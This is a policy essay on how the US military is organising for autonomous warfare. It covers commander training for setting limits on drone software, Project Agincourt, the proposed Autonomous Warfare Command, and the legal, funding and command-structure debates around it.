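David Petraeus, a retired general who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Isaac Flanagan think commanders need to change too. In their Foreign Affairs essay of March 2026, also published as *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it*, they argue that jamming and the speed of machines will force commanders to make most of their decisions before launch, including what limits to set on the software.

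Petraeus and Flanagan say that military schools do not yet teach this systematically. They want officers who can program algorithms "or direct programmers", who know how a system behaves when its sensors fail, and who treat software engineers, data scientists and electronic warfare specialists as essential staff. They also want the services to promote officers for these abilities, because ambitious officers learn what leads to promotion.

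The practical proposals are modest. Staff colleges would add autonomous systems to their existing war games, and regional commanders would issue provisional guidance for units to test. The people who write new concepts would work beside those units. This would avoid some of the delay in revising joint doctrine.

The essay's most convincing claim is that setting limits is a commander's job, for the same reason that choosing a recogniser's threshold is. Its prediction that the side waiting for human approval will lose has less support. Its main example, the Ukrainian assault near Kharkiv, succeeded with people steering every machine. Petraeus and Flanagan also warn that if two sides' autonomous systems respond to each other, a battle could escalate within minutes without any commander intending it. In that case, waiting for approval might prevent the battle.

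Commanders who have to program need very different training from those who only direct programmers. If American units updated their drone software every two weeks, as Ukrainian units do, a commander who held a post for two years would see about fifty versions. She could not study them all, and programming skills she learned as a lieutenant might make her overconfident. In the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers most often on an algorithm's advice, which suggests this danger may be real.

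Specialists cannot set the limits on an autonomous system without the commander. Suppose an admiral sends armed uncrewed boats to keep enemy warships away from a convoy. A specialist knows that at night the software confuses coastguard cutters with warships. Only the admiral can decide whether the danger of sinking a cutter, and perhaps widening the war, is worse than the danger of letting a warship near the convoy. She can get the information she needs without reading any code by asking which ships the software confuses. Otherwise, the specialist may not mention the cutters, because nobody has told him that they patrol there.

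A commander can therefore leave the detailed technical knowledge to specialists if she knows what to ask them. The Army already runs a course on robotic tactics for leaders at Fort Benning in Georgia, where students practised on a simulator for small attack drones in February 2026. That practice teaches them something about what a pilot can do. To practise setting limits, they would need an exercise in which they write the order, lose the link, and then see what the software does in a situation the order did not cover.

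Carnegie Endowment (2026) also recommends placing technically skilled people in fighting units as well as in headquarters, and rewarding them for candour. But it calls for the Pentagon's workforce to accept more industrial and operational risk, which could make a specialist who advises grounding a drone seem too cautious. Commanders should therefore make clear which risks they want people to accept. Buying from a small company that may fail risks money, while flying a drone in conditions its recogniser hasn't been tested in can endanger drivers on the road.

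### From one manager to a new command

In the United States, the Army, Navy and other services normally recruit, train and equip troops, while eleven *combatant commands* direct them in operations. Special Operations Command is a partial exception because it also has its own budget and can buy equipment.

At the start of July 2026, Hegseth put the Pentagon's scattered work on uncrewed systems under one manager (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). The direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems oversees their development, purchasing, fielding and maintenance (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). The office also took over the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Defense Innovation Unit (which buys commercial technology) and a task force against enemy drones.

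Earlier in the year the Pentagon had planned a *sub-unified command*, a smaller organisation within an existing combatant command. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) argued that even this would give drones a permanent organisation with its own doctrine and steady demand for equipment. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, was meanwhile setting up its own autonomous warfare command. A statement published by Joint Base San Antonio lists drug cartels and natural disasters among the command's concerns.

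On 30 September Hegseth announced a full combatant command under a four-star officer, according to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command doesn't exist yet, despite that headline. It would be the twelfth combatant command and the first new one since Space Command in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. It would have its own people, budget, purchasing powers and careers for officers and enlisted troops, and would support the regional commands, according to the retired Australian general Mick Ryan's summary of Hegseth's two-page memo in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*.

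During the first year, Project Agincourt is to prepare the command. Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who has taken leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, leads it with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Strasiser knows both how operators use uncrewed systems and how testers examine them. He developed such systems for a special operations unit and was the first enlisted SEAL to graduate from the Navy's test pilot school, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*.

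Project Agincourt is meant to bring together operators, engineers and companies to develop systems in quick cycles, and to move money and decisions closer to the units that use those systems. Military Times reports that exercises and, when possible, combat would show which systems deserve more money. Combat shows how a drone copes with real jamming, which few test ranges can reproduce, but it is a poor way to measure how often target-recognition software mistakes civilians for soldiers, because each mistake may kill someone and the unit may never learn of it.

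The day after the speech, the Army began to reorganise. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Telle ordered an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and a single executive with purchasing authority. He also wants autonomous units in branches from armour to engineering, and systems for reconnaissance, resupply and clearing obstacles by fiscal year 2028. According to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth said on 14 October that each service would set up its own part of the new command.

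West and Strasiser set the next deadlines in an internal memo of 30 November, which Vincent reported on 2 December. The table also includes the date for Project Meridian.

| Deadline | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and instruct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send President Trump a nominee for commander |
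| 28 January 2027 | Project Meridian delivers its report |
| 1 October 2027 | The command begins initial operations |

According to the memo, the command's officially approved mission is to work with industry to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces quickly, adapt them, and make the enemy spend more than the United States does. The approved wording does not mention testing, supervisor training or human judgement. The services could still handle these, but a commander will probably pay most attention to the tasks in the mission statement.

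Much else is undecided or unannounced, including how many people the command would have, which forces it would control and how it would relate to the services' existing programmes. The present reporting lines are also unclear. Military Times wrote that the July manager reports to the deputy secretary of defense, Steven Feinberg, while Vincent writes that West and Strasiser, who now run that office, report to Hegseth. It is also unknown whether the command would approve software updates or certify operators, tasks that Directive 3000.09 now leaves to the services.

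### Law and money

Reports differ on whether Hegseth needs Congress to create the command. Vincent writes that it requires a statute, while National Law Review says the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. National Law Review seems right about the command itself, since Trump re-established Space Command in 2019. But the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation.

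West and Strasiser's memo says that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He can delegate only powers he already has, so a command created this way might have a general and a headquarters but still depend on the services for most of its money and people.

On 12 June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defence policy bill that would authorise a command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The command would have its own budget line, career paths and authority to run operational tests, but narrower purchasing powers than Hegseth wants. The House bill did not include the command. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that lawmakers in both chambers worried that the Pentagon was not using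 flexible powers they had already granted.

The start-up money is uncertain too. The Pentagon asked for about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, nearly all of it through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported in October that the bill might not pass. John Ferrari, a retired Army major general, told Defense One that the money would arrive by Christmas or not at all, because a new Congress takes over in January. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*, which relays the interview, quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said an earlier tax and spending law already funds the expansion of uncrewed systems. But when asked earlier about backup plans, a Defense Department official repeated the request for $54 billion.

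Steady funding also matters for supervision. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators say that progress in several areas, including drones, needs steady increases in funding and will not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". A single large payment can buy drones, but instructors, testers and technicians need salaries every year. If the drones arrive without money for those salaries, units will have more machines for each person who understands them.

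### The case for one command

Supporters expect a separate command to impose common standards. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote that the command would standardise how all the services use uncrewed systems in combat. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises a paper that criticises the services for each building their own software to coordinate drones, even after the Pentagon chose Maven as the shared basis in March. The paper recommends that the government own this software, use it in training from the start and build evaluation into it.

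Common standards would help supervisors directly. An operator who moved to a joint unit would see the same symbol for a lost link. If the Army discovered that a version of its recognition software mistakes snowploughs for tanks, the Marines would hear about it before they used that version.

Experts are also scarce, and a service that gives priority to ships or tanks may neglect them. The United States has already seen this with Cyber Command, which became a full combatant command in 2018. Joshua Stiefel, who co-chairs a commission on the subject, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the command's problems lie in *force generation*, the recruiting and training that the services do. So a command can't make up for weak specialists if other organisations still recruit and train them. This favours Hegseth's plan to give the new command its own career paths. Another proposal, described by George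 Washington University, would create a Digital Warfare Corps, in effect a new service, to supply specialists to a digital command.

Ryan also sees an advantage in bringing companies closer to operators, so that companies develop technology with troops instead of just for them. He adds that this still requires safeguards against corruption. Hegseth argues that civilian leaders can push for change but that only military command structures will make it last.

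### The case for keeping drones in ordinary units

Opponents object that most combatant commands cover a region or a function, while the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command would be built around a type of equipment. In Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots*, Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute says many robots will become part of a soldier's personal equipment, so the services should integrate them at the lowest levels. Autonomy Global's *A Drone Combatant Command* notes that brigades, fleets and air bases already operate drones. It adds that Cyber Command deals with a domain of war, whereas drones are a technology used in several domains.

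Integration matters most during a mission. David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute, which weapons contractors help to fund, warns that a central command could make drones less responsive to the commanders who need them and create a gap an enemy could exploit. Drones that took orders from a distant command while flying over another commander's troops would split the chain of command, much as happened in Uruzgan.

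Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Defense One that a command that only buys equipment would be unusual. He said a better model would be an agency with its own budget, such as the Missile Defense Agency, which develops systems and hands them to the services. He thinks it would be a very bad idea for the command to take over the services' drone operations. Hegseth has said he wants the command to become the Pentagon's main buyer of autonomous technology, but the published plans do not settle what part it would play in operations.

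Other critics in Responsible Statecraft expect the Senate's version to bring duplication and expense. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute points out that Hegseth wanted to cut the number of four-star generals by 20 per cent, and predicts that the command would act as a sales team for robots. This is a particular concern if the command also runs the operational tests, as the Senate bill would allow, because its commander would be judging systems that he had bought and recommended. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center fears that troops will lose the ability to fight without robots and will need that ability when an enemy disrupts the machines.

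Both sides have good arguments, but for different parts of the work. Ukraine has both a separate branch and drone battalions in its brigades, so a country can combine the two approaches. No official plan divides the tasks as this table does, but doing so would keep most of the advantages of each approach.

| Task | Who seems best placed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Data formats and display symbols | The new command | All services have to use the same ones |
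| Schools for specialists | The new command, with posts in ordinary units | Instructors are scarce, but graduates have to know the units they advise |
| Final tests of new weapons | Testers outside the command | The buyer should not judge its own purchase |
| Radios and frequencies | The unit | The enemy can change its jamming within days |
| Directing missions | Regional commanders and their units | They know where friendly troops are and answer for the result |

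Software updates are difficult to manage under this scheme because they can arrive faster than a central office can test them. If a manufacturer sends a new version every two weeks and the office needs three weeks to test each one, it finishes only four of the six versions that arrive in twelve weeks. It has to skip some or let units use untested software. That may be acceptable for radios but not for target selection, so somebody in the unit has to recognise which kind of change has arrived. A 390A technician or 49B officer could do this if the commander has given them the authority to refuse the update.
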